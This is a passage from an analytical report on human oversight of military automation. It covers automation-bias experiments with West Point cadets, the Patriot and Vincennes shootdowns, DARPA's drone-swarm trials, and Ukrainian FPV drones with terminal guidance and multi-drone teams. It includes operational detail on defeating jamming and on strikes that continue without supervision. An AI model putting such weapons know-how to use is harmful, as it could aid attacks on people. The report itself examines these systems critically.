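A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the algorithm's answer against the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right. For the trials in these rounds in which it was wrong,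 the estimated rates were 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

Neither experiment closely resembles operating a Patriot. Participants formed their own opinion first and could then change it, whereas in automatic mode the machine's answer comes first and stands unless the crew intervene, which probably makes deference easier. The cadets' survey also took a median of twelve minutes, too short for boredom to set in. Kahn and colleagues could not test the errors people make by failing to act when the machine raises no alarm.

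Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, improving the software will result in fewer mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

### Whether training and displays can repair supervision

The inquiries largely took the view that the 2003 crews were badly prepared, and that better training and equipment would let supervisors do their job. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over a battery, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

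The cadets' results are the best experimental evidence for the reply. The cadets followed bad advice less often and paid attention to how well its source had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the source had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, whereas the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Training is a plausible cause, since West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions under pressure. But this is not established, because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and people who choose a military academy differ from their contemporaries in other ways.

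The cadets rejected correct advice from the algorithm as often as the other group did, in about 45 per cent of trials. With a weapon, rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as accepting wrong advice. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Teaching crews to distrust the machine would therefore only replace some accidents with others.

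The Vincennes shootdown also supports the case for better displays. The ship's screens did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during the fight the crew had to work it out in their heads or on paper from altitudes taken at different times. Several believed the climbing airliner was diving. Ding reports that an engineer with combat experience had pushed unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. By his account, crews usually get to try military software only when it is too late to change the design.

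The Army reformed Patriot after 2003. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, adding oversight to the decision to fire, and teaching crews to question a classification by practicing on incidents like the two shootdowns. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and it still reassigned people before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

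Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made a large difference in 2003, because the identification faults left them little time and information. That seems right for the Tornado, where the most useful fixes, a working cockpit warning, narrower criteria and a proper link to headquarters, were outside the crew's control. The argument is less convincing for the F/A-18, because a director with more practice might have remembered what "ready" meant in automatic mode.

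Poor training was still contributing to such accidents two decades later. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired on US Navy jets over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy partly blamed a lack of joint training with the rest of the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people aboard the cruiser willing to challenge a decision. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

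After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control over the Patriot units in Iraq, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers that this order effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. There were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down after the order.

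## DARPA's OFFSET trials, with one commander and a hundred robots

When the US Air Force put one pilot in charge of four Predators, the pilot still had to direct each aircraft separately. DARPA tried to remove that burden with software that lets robots divide a job among themselves, so that a person can command them as a group.

### CODE and flying without a link

DARPA began with fairly large drones. DARPA (2015) described Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme in which several aircraft would find and attack targets under "a single human mission supervisor". A denied environment is one where the enemy jams radio links and satellite navigation. Popular Science's *DARPA Wants Drones To Hunt In Packs* gave an initial goal of six drones per person. According to DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, the drones would recommend joint actions and the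 supervisor would approve or reject them. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with the human in the loop.

A supervisor can approve drones' actions only while the communications link works. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). CODE's designers wanted the group to carry on and adapt when it lost contact.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in the Arizona desert with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A commander gave the group its objectives. In scenarios with no communications or GPS for long periods, the aircraft then searched for and engaged targets behind a simulated air-defence network. Some targets were planned and others appeared during the mission. In February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated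 ones flew four more runs against virtual targets, again without communications and GPS. The real aircraft were stand-ins with about a tenth of the speed and performance of the ones DARPA had in mind.

DARPA judged the final trials a success. If the link to the robots goes down, no human can approve an attack on a target that appears afterward, so the software must either hold its fire or attack without approval. DARPA does not explain in its accounts which rule the simulated attacks followed. The agency arranged for the Navy to take over the software in 2019.

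### OFFSET's mock raids

From 2017 to 2021 DARPA ran OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme with much smaller and more numerous robots. It aimed to give a small infantry unit in a city up to 250 drones and ground robots. *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) quotes the programme's manager, Timothy Chung, as saying he didn't want "100-250 Soldiers or Marines running around with joysticks". He also thought that lessons from controlling five robots would not carry over to a hundred.

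Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a complete system from small commercial drones and rovers. The cheapest of Raytheon's drones cost about $750. The teams tested their systems in mock towns where the US military trains. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The two teams together brought more than 300 robots to it.

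In the scenario, an enemy held a town of about 45 buildings and was developing a biological weapon there. The robots had to scout the town, find the most important target and secure it. Square bar codes stood for the things the robots had to find, as in an earlier raid in Mississippi described in DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020). A robot's camera read each code, and its software looked up whether the code meant an enemy, a civilian, a bomb, a medic or a clue.

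Bluetooth signals stood in for weapons. A robot with the right simulated payload could disable a bomb or secure an enemy fighter by coming close enough. If the bomb or fighter "neutralised" the robot first, the robot had to stop its task until a medic revived it. Some targets were "fortified", so several robots had to reach them at the same time.

DARPA called both fleets swarms. In the stricter sense, a swarm is a large team whose behaviour arises from exchanges among the robots. Raytheon's fleet was closer to a centrally directed team, because one program, the dispatcher, turned the commander's orders into tasks for particular robots. The robots then found their own routes and avoided obstacles.

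### Commanding by plays

In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams, a computer scientist at the university who worked on Raytheon's system, compares its commander to an American football quarterback. A quarterback picks a ready-made play and adjusts it to the weather and the opposing team. The swarm commander likewise picks and adjusts plays such as "surveil this building", which the engineers called tactics.

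Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how this works:

1. Before the mission, the team writes a plan that combines many plays into phases.
2. The commander puts on a virtual-reality headset and sees a three-dimensional model of the town, with an icon for each robot. Triggering a phase sends dozens of robots out at once.
3. To add a play, the commander points at a building and chooses one from a menu. The dispatcher picks nearby robots that have suitable cameras.
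4. The robots carry out the play. A drone with a low battery can call for a replacement and fly home.
5. When a robot reads a bar code, an icon appears on the model. An enemy's icon has a ring around it to show how close a robot can safely get.

Northrop Grumman's operator drew areas and routes on a map with a mouse. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which nine plays and fourteen drawn shapes or settings were enough to send out every available robot. At Fort Campbell, one operator controlled 174 robots this way, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

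That operator worked with a separate swarm commander who made the decisions, a "health engineer" who watched for faults, and a field officer who ran the launch area with eight or nine assistants. Taranta and colleagues write that each role carried about as much responsibility as one person could handle. Raytheon's commander also had people to change batteries and watch for accidents, and often took spoken instructions from a colleague who decided which plays to run. As with the Predator, these missions needed many people besides those at the controls.

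### Measuring the commander's workload

Adams and colleagues studied Raytheon's two commanders at Fort Campbell. Both were experts who had worked on the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week, so the results don't show what an ordinary soldier could do after a short course.

The team ran twenty shifts, and the researchers collected data in twelve. Because of rain, four of these were held in a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only simulated robots. The other eight took place in the mock town with fleets of 27 to 190 robots, and most of these shifts mixed real and simulated robots. In the shift with the largest fleet, the two commanders split the town. The best example of one person with a hundred robots is the shift of 16 November, when a single commander sent out 103 different robots, some of them simulated, in about two hours.

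During each shift the commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these signals into scores for mental, physical, hearing and speaking effort. Every five seconds, the researchers combined the scores into an overall workload figure from 0 to 100, and they counted 60 or more as overload. They also asked the commander to rate his or her own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

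The method can score effort too low or too high. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual effort, which is probably a large part of watching a hundred icons. They instead used an average from a model of a person supervising one drone, so the score would rise too little if the commander suddenly struggled to follow the icons. Stress also raises heart rate and breathing, which the researchers think inflated the scores for physical effort.

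The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 per cent. At five seconds each, that comes to half an hour in about 17 hours. Some overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and it clustered in the hard moments:

| Period | Estimates | Overloaded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
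| 17 November, midday shift, high wind and network failures | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |
| All twelve shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |

### What overloaded them

Commanders could send out a prepared plan with little effort, even when it launched dozens of robots. They became overloaded when the automation stopped working as they expected and they had to deal with robots individually.

On 16 November the plan was to launch all 91 real robots at once to impress the visitors, but the robots got in each other's way over the launch area. The commander would normally have let them clear the congestion themselves, but because people were watching, he or she began issuing new plays within minutes. The highest score of the study, 70, came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still stuck and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The longest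 overload of that shift, 3 minutes 35 seconds, had a similar cause, as the commander tried to find out how many robots were still working.

The longest overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, on 17 November, a day when the fleet was mostly grounded. The mobile network kept failing, the team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated robots, and the commander was trying to get orders through. The commander's workload depended more on how much was going wrong than on how many robots there were.

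In another shift, the dispatcher could not reliably keep real and simulated drones apart, so the commander had to pick out simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people nearby. That commander described feeling "red lined" whenever selecting drones by hand went on for long. Both commanders also found it tiring to answer colleagues' questions, because each time they had to stop what they were doing and then find their place again.

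### Which missions they completed

Adams and colleagues conclude that the commanders successfully completed their missions, but their evidence is mainly about workload, and the accounts of individual shifts are mixed. On 16 November, the aim was to show visitors a fast, continuous launch, and 74 of the 91 real robots launched in the first 35 minutes. On 17 November, network failures took up most of the first hour and a half, and then older drones began falling from the sky, probably because of the wind. In the final shift, the commanders ordered five drones to attack a fortified target, but only one took off.

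Northrop Grumman's team mostly did not get past the scouting phase. Its rovers could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings by themselves. OFFSET therefore provides good evidence that one trained person can send a hundred robots to search a town, but much less evidence that one person can direct them through a raid.

### Bar codes instead of people

The trials did not test whether a commander could judge if real people were lawful targets. Bar codes represented enemy fighters, and once a camera had read a code correctly, a lookup table identified what it stood for. Unlike a real person, a fighter represented by a bar code could not surrender, hide a weapon or turn out to be a civilian.

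Northrop Grumman's software used codes with two layers. From a distance, a robot could read only the outer layer, which might show that it was looking at a person. Closer up, it could read the inner layer, which showed whether the person was hostile. A robot in the game could therefore identify a hostile person by flying closer, whereas hours of watching at Uruzgan did not establish whether the people there were hostile.

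Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software that has to recognise real objects would make more mistakes, and that handling them might raise the commander's workload. A commander could check doubtful cases on live video, but the researchers expect even a few video feeds to add to the work. In earlier trials, the team found video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, the network had little capacity, and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings there was no link.

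The researchers also measured how hard the commanders were working but not how well they understood the situation. A commander with a low workload can still miss something important. The network often failed, but no enemy was trying to jam it.

### How many robots one person can run

Long before OFFSET, researchers had a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can run effectively. Taranta and colleagues trace it to a 2003 proposal by Olsen and Goodrich. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must spend attending to it.

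Suppose that a robot can work for 60 seconds after each instruction, and that giving an instruction takes 15 seconds. When the operator finishes with the first robot, she has 60 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can instruct 60 ÷ 15 = 4 others. Counting the first robot as well, she can run five:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

This is too optimistic, because it treats the operator as always ready to start on the next robot. Cummings and Mitchell, two researchers who study the supervision of drones, corrected it by adding waiting time. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because she needs a moment to remember what it was doing, or because she has not noticed that it needs her. If each interaction involves 15 seconds of waiting, the answer drops from five to three:

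fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

Even the corrected formula uses averages, so it fails when several robots need attention at once. If all five robots reach a line of trees at the same moment, the operator needs 15 seconds for each, and the fifth robot waits a full minute, by which time it may have crashed. Robots that launch together tend to get stuck at the same time, as the commander found on 16 November. The time a Patriot supervisor needs to veto several attacks adds up in the same way.

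The formula also applies only to robots that work independently. Taranta and colleagues repeat an example from the researcher Michael Lewis, in which two robots push a box by its corners. The operator has to keep switching between them, because each push changes what the other robot should do next. Adding a robot to a job like this can more than double the operator's work. OFFSET's fortified targets posed the same problem because they needed several robots at once.

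In earlier experiments, one person could command eight to twelve robots. With 15-second interactions, a commander could handle a hundred robots individually only if each could operate alone for nearly 25 minutes, and the batteries in OFFSET's small drones lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Plays get around this limit because one instruction directs many robots. An operator with a fan-out of five can run a hundred robots in five groups of twenty, provided that each group needs no more attention than a single robot would. The commanders lost this advantage when they had to select robots by hand.

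### Experiments in 2026

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, April 2026) examined what happens when the size of a swarm changes, as it would if an enemy shot down some of the drones. The researchers showed 34 people online a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones varied between 4 and 24.

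When the swarm had just grown or shrunk by two or four drones, the direction of the change hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect how hard people rated the task. They generally rated a given number of drones as no harder, and sometimes easier, after watching a slightly smaller swarm, and as equally hard or harder after watching a slightly larger one. After changes of eight or more drones, this pattern in the ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew and improved when it shrank.

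Hunt and colleagues suggest that effort lingers after a small reduction, and that a large change shocks people into starting afresh. But they had predicted that larger changes would move the workload ratings further from normal, and the ratings moved less. A simpler explanation may be that people tend to repeat their previous rating unless the difference is obvious. The safest conclusion is that a commander's sense of being overloaded is an unreliable guide to performance just after the fleet has changed size. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling surprises.

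*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to OFFSET's. Six professional drone pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed them a three-dimensional model. The pilots kept a good grasp of events with five to ten drones. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and reacted to problems as they came up.

Five to ten is far fewer than a hundred, but the two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues measured awareness, while Adams and colleagues measured workload. A person who waits for alerts can have a manageable workload without knowing what most of the fleet is doing. That may be good enough for inspecting buildings, but a supervisor of armed drones who waits for alerts will probably miss any mistake that the software does not flag. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and Hunt and colleagues note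 that fan-out varies so much with the task and the interface that no single number applies everywhere.

### Steering a hundred robots and judging a hundred attacks

A play saves attention because the commander makes one decision for many robots. This works for searching a building, since it rarely matters which drone looks at which wall. But it doesn't work for deciding whom to attack, because if twenty drones find twenty trucks, the commander has to judge each truck separately.

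A hundred judgements at 15 seconds each take 25 minutes, and many of the small drones would run out of battery while waiting for approval. The commander could save time by approving the whole list at once, but that would mean accepting the software's judgement of each truck, which automation bias makes tempting.

The commander also needs an up-to-date picture. During one of Raytheon's network failures, the positions on the commander's model were at least half a minute old, but the team kept issuing orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterwards. If the drones had been armed and had struck fifteen seconds after finding a target, the alert would have reached the commander after the strike.

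## Ukrainian FPV drones that finish an attack on a target the pilot has marked

The standard weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge that a pilot steers into its target while watching its camera feed. If the link fails, the pilot usually loses the drone, whereas the network failure in the OFFSET trials left the commander without information for a while. Ukraine's armed forces expected to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*.

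### Why the link fails near the target

The link between pilot and drone tends to fail on the final approach, when the pilot most needs it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why, drawing on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers.

A portable jammer on a tank or command post drowns out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so the drone flies normally until it is close to the target. At 20 metres a second, it takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that zone, and the pilot has to do the most precise steering of the flight with a broken video picture or none. Russian units also use larger jammers that cover much wider areas, and Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. By 2024, portable jammers had spread from the most valuable equipment to trenches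 and ordinary vehicles, according to a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor.

Terrain can also disrupt the radio link. Radio control needs a fairly clear line between the antennas, but a drone has to descend to hit a ground target. If the pilot's antenna is two metres up and the target is 20 kilometres away, the curve of the Earth alone blocks that line once the drone drops below about 12 metres. Hills and trees block it sooner. A relay can help, but units don't always have one.

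Even a working link can be too slow. CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres.

A failed attack wastes the time of a whole crew. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), hitting a target with one FPV drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If the crew sends several drones, each needs its own pilot. The Predator's control station held two or three people, but the aircraft could be reused after an attack.

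With better guidance, the crew stays the same size but needs fewer attempts per target. According to the 2025 study, a target that used to take eight or nine drones often takes one or two with guidance. Learning to use the guidance takes between half an hour and a day, whereas flying an FPV drone well by hand takes long practice. Giving one operator several drones also reduces the number of people needed, and some Ukrainian units have begun to do this.

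### A cable or an onboard computer

One way to avoid jamming is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. Jammers cannot reach the signal inside the cable, and the link still works when the drone is behind a hill or below the horizon. The pilot has a clear picture until impact and can still steer away at the last moment.

However, the spool adds weight, the length of the cable limits the drone's range, and the cable can snag or snap. The Pulitzer Center reports that one Ukrainian unit opened a separate workshop for these drones, and that Russia adopted fibre much earlier than Ukraine did. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that fibre became so expensive in 2026 that Ukraine's defence ministry let manufacturers adjust their contract prices. Even so, the front received nearly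 as many fibre-optic drones in under four months as in the whole of the previous year. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimates that 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones and 24 per cent of Russian ones use fibre, though these figures are rough at best.

The alternative is terminal guidance, software on the drone that steers it through the last stretch to a target the pilot has marked. It usually runs on a small add-on module with its own computer. The 2025 CSIS study puts the price of one company's module at $50 to $100, and Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* puts it at about $70. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a complete $500-class drone with terminal guidance that reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 kilometres away. Terminal guidance adds little weight and needs no cable, but if the link fails after the pilot marks the target, the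 pilot can no longer change or stop the attack.

### A guided attack, step by step

The company behind the $70 module is The Fourth Law. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, used to make cameras that let people watch their pets and throw them treats. Its TFL-1 system takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, a report from October 2026, says that dozens of Ukrainian units already use a drone with this system. NPR's reporters watched a test outside Kyiv in which an unarmed drone chased a dilapidated car with an employee at the wheel. With the details that CSIS adds from its own demonstration, an attack goes roughly like this:

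1. The pilot flies the drone by radio to the area of the target and looks for it on the screen.
2. The pilot picks out a vehicle in an enlarged part of the picture and marks it. In NPR's test, a red flash confirmed the lock.
3. The pilot lets go of the control stick. One algorithm follows the vehicle through the camera's pictures while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the vehicle's outline as it moves.
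4. A jammer or a hill cuts the link, and the pilot's screen goes blank. The drone flies on, because it needs only its own camera and computer to follow the vehicle.
5. The drone hits or misses. The crew may have to send another drone to find out which.

Simpler trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose a truck when it drives into shadow. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his software recognises the target itself, so it can keep tracking it through shadows and treelines.

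The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack in which the link failed. A Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka, and jammers had defeated two attacks on it with ordinary FPV drones. A pilot called Lipa then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His navigator checked the building against a digital map and agreed that it was the target. Lipa flicked a switch, the drone dived and the signal disappeared. The drone hit an outside wall and exploded. The crew could not tell whether it had harmed anyone inside.

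Guidance also lets pilots attack from farther away. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot called Mex said of what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

### How often guided drones hit

The published hit rates come mostly from people who make, buy or fly these drones:

| Who gave the figures | Without guidance | With guidance |
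|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian official, quoted by Reuters in 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction |
| Soldiers and companies interviewed by CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Azhnyuk, on one brigade, in the Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80%, as a preliminary result |

The figures agree fairly well, but none comes from a controlled comparison, in which the same crews attack similar targets with and without guidance. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. The CSIS study also gives skilled pilots a hit rate of 30 to 50 per cent without guidance, so for them guidance would roughly double the rate rather than multiply it by four or more. And if pilots switch the guidance on mainly when they can see the target well, some of the improvement comes from their choice of targets.

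Technicians who work with these weapons told the New York Times that they tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. DW reports complaints that the HX-2, a German drone with AI, had a low hit rate in test deployments in 2025. Many of the drones were not fit to fly or crashed soon after take-off, so the problem may have been the aircraft more than the guidance.

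In September 2026 Ukraine held its first large trial in which every manufacturer faced the same test. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Manufacturers needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six out of seven did.

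That is a modest standard. If a module hits with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of passing is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A module that hits half the time would pass the test half the time, and one that hits 75 per cent of the time would pass 84 per cent of the time. If all seven modules hit 75 per cent of the time, about six would pass. The result is therefore consistent with the claimed hit rate of 70 to 80 per cent, but also with noticeably higher or lower rates. The ministry did not list jamming among the test conditions.

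An army can find the module worth buying without knowing the exact hit rate. Suppose a plain drone costs $500 and hits 40 per cent of the time, or $1,250 per hit. A $70 module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate to 46 per cent.

### How many drones have guidance

In 2024 Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones, of which 10,000, or about 0.5 per cent, had AI guidance. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of their 2025 drone purchases, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

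They probably fell well short. By the end of 2025 one large supplier, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules, according to the New York Times, enough for under 2 per cent of 3 million FPV drones. Other companies were also selling modules, but the newspaper found drones under full human control "far more abundant". The Kyiv Independent, however, calls this kind of guidance "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. Both could be right if many units had some guided drones and saved them for difficult targets.

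Successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, although they may still be a small share of all strikes. By then, more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making drones with AI, LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that FPV drones got this guidance on a large scale from 2025, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026 and began hitting Russian supply convoys.

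### What the pilot can no longer stop

People still make the main decisions before the drone locks on. A commander orders the attack, and the pilot finds and marks the target. Soldiers also decide on each mission whether to use the guidance, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*.

The pilot can also call off the attack after the lock, as long as the link holds. The New York Times watched a NORDA test pilot, Janusz, send an unarmed drone at a moving car. The drone dived at the car twice, and each time he took back control at the last moment and turned it away. He could not have done this if a jammer beside the car had cut the link.

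Before terminal guidance, a broken link usually ended the attack, which gave anyone near the target some crude protection. Now the drone continues the attack unsupervised. Suppose a pilot marks a military truck on an empty road, the link fails a few seconds later, and a bus then pulls up beside the truck. The pilot can neither see the bus nor steer the drone away. A pilot with a fibre-optic cable could still steer the drone into a field, as a Predator's sensor operator could with a missile.

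A drone can fly unsupervised for longer if its guidance can take control farther from the target. NORDA's early modules could take control 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 they could do so from 2,000 metres. At 20 metres a second, that raises the longest unsupervised flight from 20 seconds to 100. In 100 seconds a person can walk about 140 metres, far enough to reach a truck that had no one near it when the pilot marked it.

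The software may also stop following the object the pilot chose. The New York Times points out that Janusz's test was an easy case because the drone had to follow a lone car, not one weaving through traffic or passing parked cars. If the tracker switches to another vehicle after the link has failed, the drone attacks something no person selected, even though everyone involved followed the rule that a human chooses the target.

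The software cannot be relied on to call off an attack. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that it can tell a tank from a person, but that nobody has solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian. During Janusz's test, the drone turned towards the van he was sitting in, and the screen briefly showed an option to lock on to him.

The defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets "in the final stages of interception", according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). A pilot who checks the picture and then locks onto the target has arguably met that requirement. But the drone can arrive well over a minute after that check, so it is very important what the pilot looks for before handing over control, including who else is on the road and who might soon be there.

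### An ordinary fire-and-forget weapon, or a step towards machine choice

Azhnyuk thinks people worry too much about drones like his. "These are just sort of calculators," he told NPR, and his head of testing stressed that humans select the target. The Kyiv Independent compares the technology to the focus tracking on a decent camera. The TFL-1, as NPR saw it used, is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions, like any fire-and-forget missile. The pilot loses the chance to abort, but an artillery crew cannot call back a shell either. The gunner may never have seen the target, whereas the FPV pilot was looking at it moments before.

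Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. This objection is weak for a drone like the TFL-1, because the pilot finds the target without a recommendation from the software, which takes over only afterwards. The objection applies much better to systems that propose targets.

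The more serious worry is that little has to change before the software chooses the target. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign told the New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed". The Fourth Law described to CSIS a five-step plan for full autonomy, in which terminal guidance is the first step and software that identifies and tracks targets by itself is the third. Azhnyuk told NPR it was "not unthinkable" that drones would designate their own targets some years from now.

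Some longer-range Ukrainian drones already have much of the necessary software. It recognises military equipment and places the tracking marker without waiting for a pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The attack then proceeds as it does with an FPV drone, because the tracker works the same way whether a pilot or the software placed the marker.

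Even on FPV drones, the pilot may mark a target only approximately. Mex told Reuters that his system has cars and motorcycles stored in its memory. If he sets a point when the drone is two or three kilometres from a car, he said, the software automatically adjusts to the car. This only corrects his aim when there is one car on the road, but if two are close together, it could determine which one the drone hits.

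Jamming can still defeat a drone with terminal guidance, because the pilot needs a working link until the target is marked. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian manufacturer PG Robotics, says in 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* that the better the jammers around a target, the better the link has to be for the pilot to see it. If jamming cuts the link before the drone is close enough for the pilot to recognise a truck, the pilot can't mark it. The unit can then use a drone controlled by cable, if the truck is within range, or one whose software picks the target, as Russia's V2U reportedly does.

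## Ukrainian drone teams, with one operator for several aircraft

Terminal guidance makes an attack more likely to succeed, but a crew that uses it still flies one drone at a time. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so its engineers also want each crew to fly several at once. By August 2026 journalists had described three ways Ukrainian units do this in combat: software from the company Swarmer, a system called Pasika from the company Sine Engineering, and the raids of Lasar's Group, a unit that flies heavy bomber drones. In all three, one operator handles several aircraft, but the software takes over different parts of the attack in each.

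### Swarmer's scout and two bombers

Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's software in about autumn 2024, to lay mines, according to To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025. They have since used it against Russian soldiers and equipment. The usual team is one scout with a camera and two bombers. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Journal's story with some extra technical detail, helps to fill in the steps of an attack on a trench:

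1. The operator gives the drones a zone in which to look for an enemy position. A planner and a navigator make up the rest of the crew.
2. The scout searches the zone and sends back video with possible targets marked in it.
3. The operator orders the attack.
4. The scout maps a route for the bombers. The software works out which bomber should drop first, and when, from each one's distance to the target, remaining battery and remaining bombs.
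5. The bombers keep attacking until the software recognises that the target is destroyed, unless the operator aborts the mission.

The sources differ on whether step 3 comes after step 2. In the Journal's version, the operator gives the drones a zone and "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that she waits for the scout to find something, or that she gives a standing order before anyone has seen a target. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes her ordering strikes from the scout's video. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article in The Straits Times, describes her using the scout to find a target, which the bombers then attack automatically. If she sees the trench first, she is in the loop. If she gives a standing order, the software selects the trench and she is on the loop at best. Swarmer's statement that a human ultimately decides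 whether to pull the trigger does not specify when the human decides.

In step 5, a single order could cover up to 50 small bombs, since each bomber can carry as many as 25. If a soldier tries to surrender after the first bomb, the operator can stop the attack only if she is still watching the video and can get an abort through. The abort may be delayed, because the system can work with as little as one transmission a minute from the operator, which gives the enemy less to interfere with.

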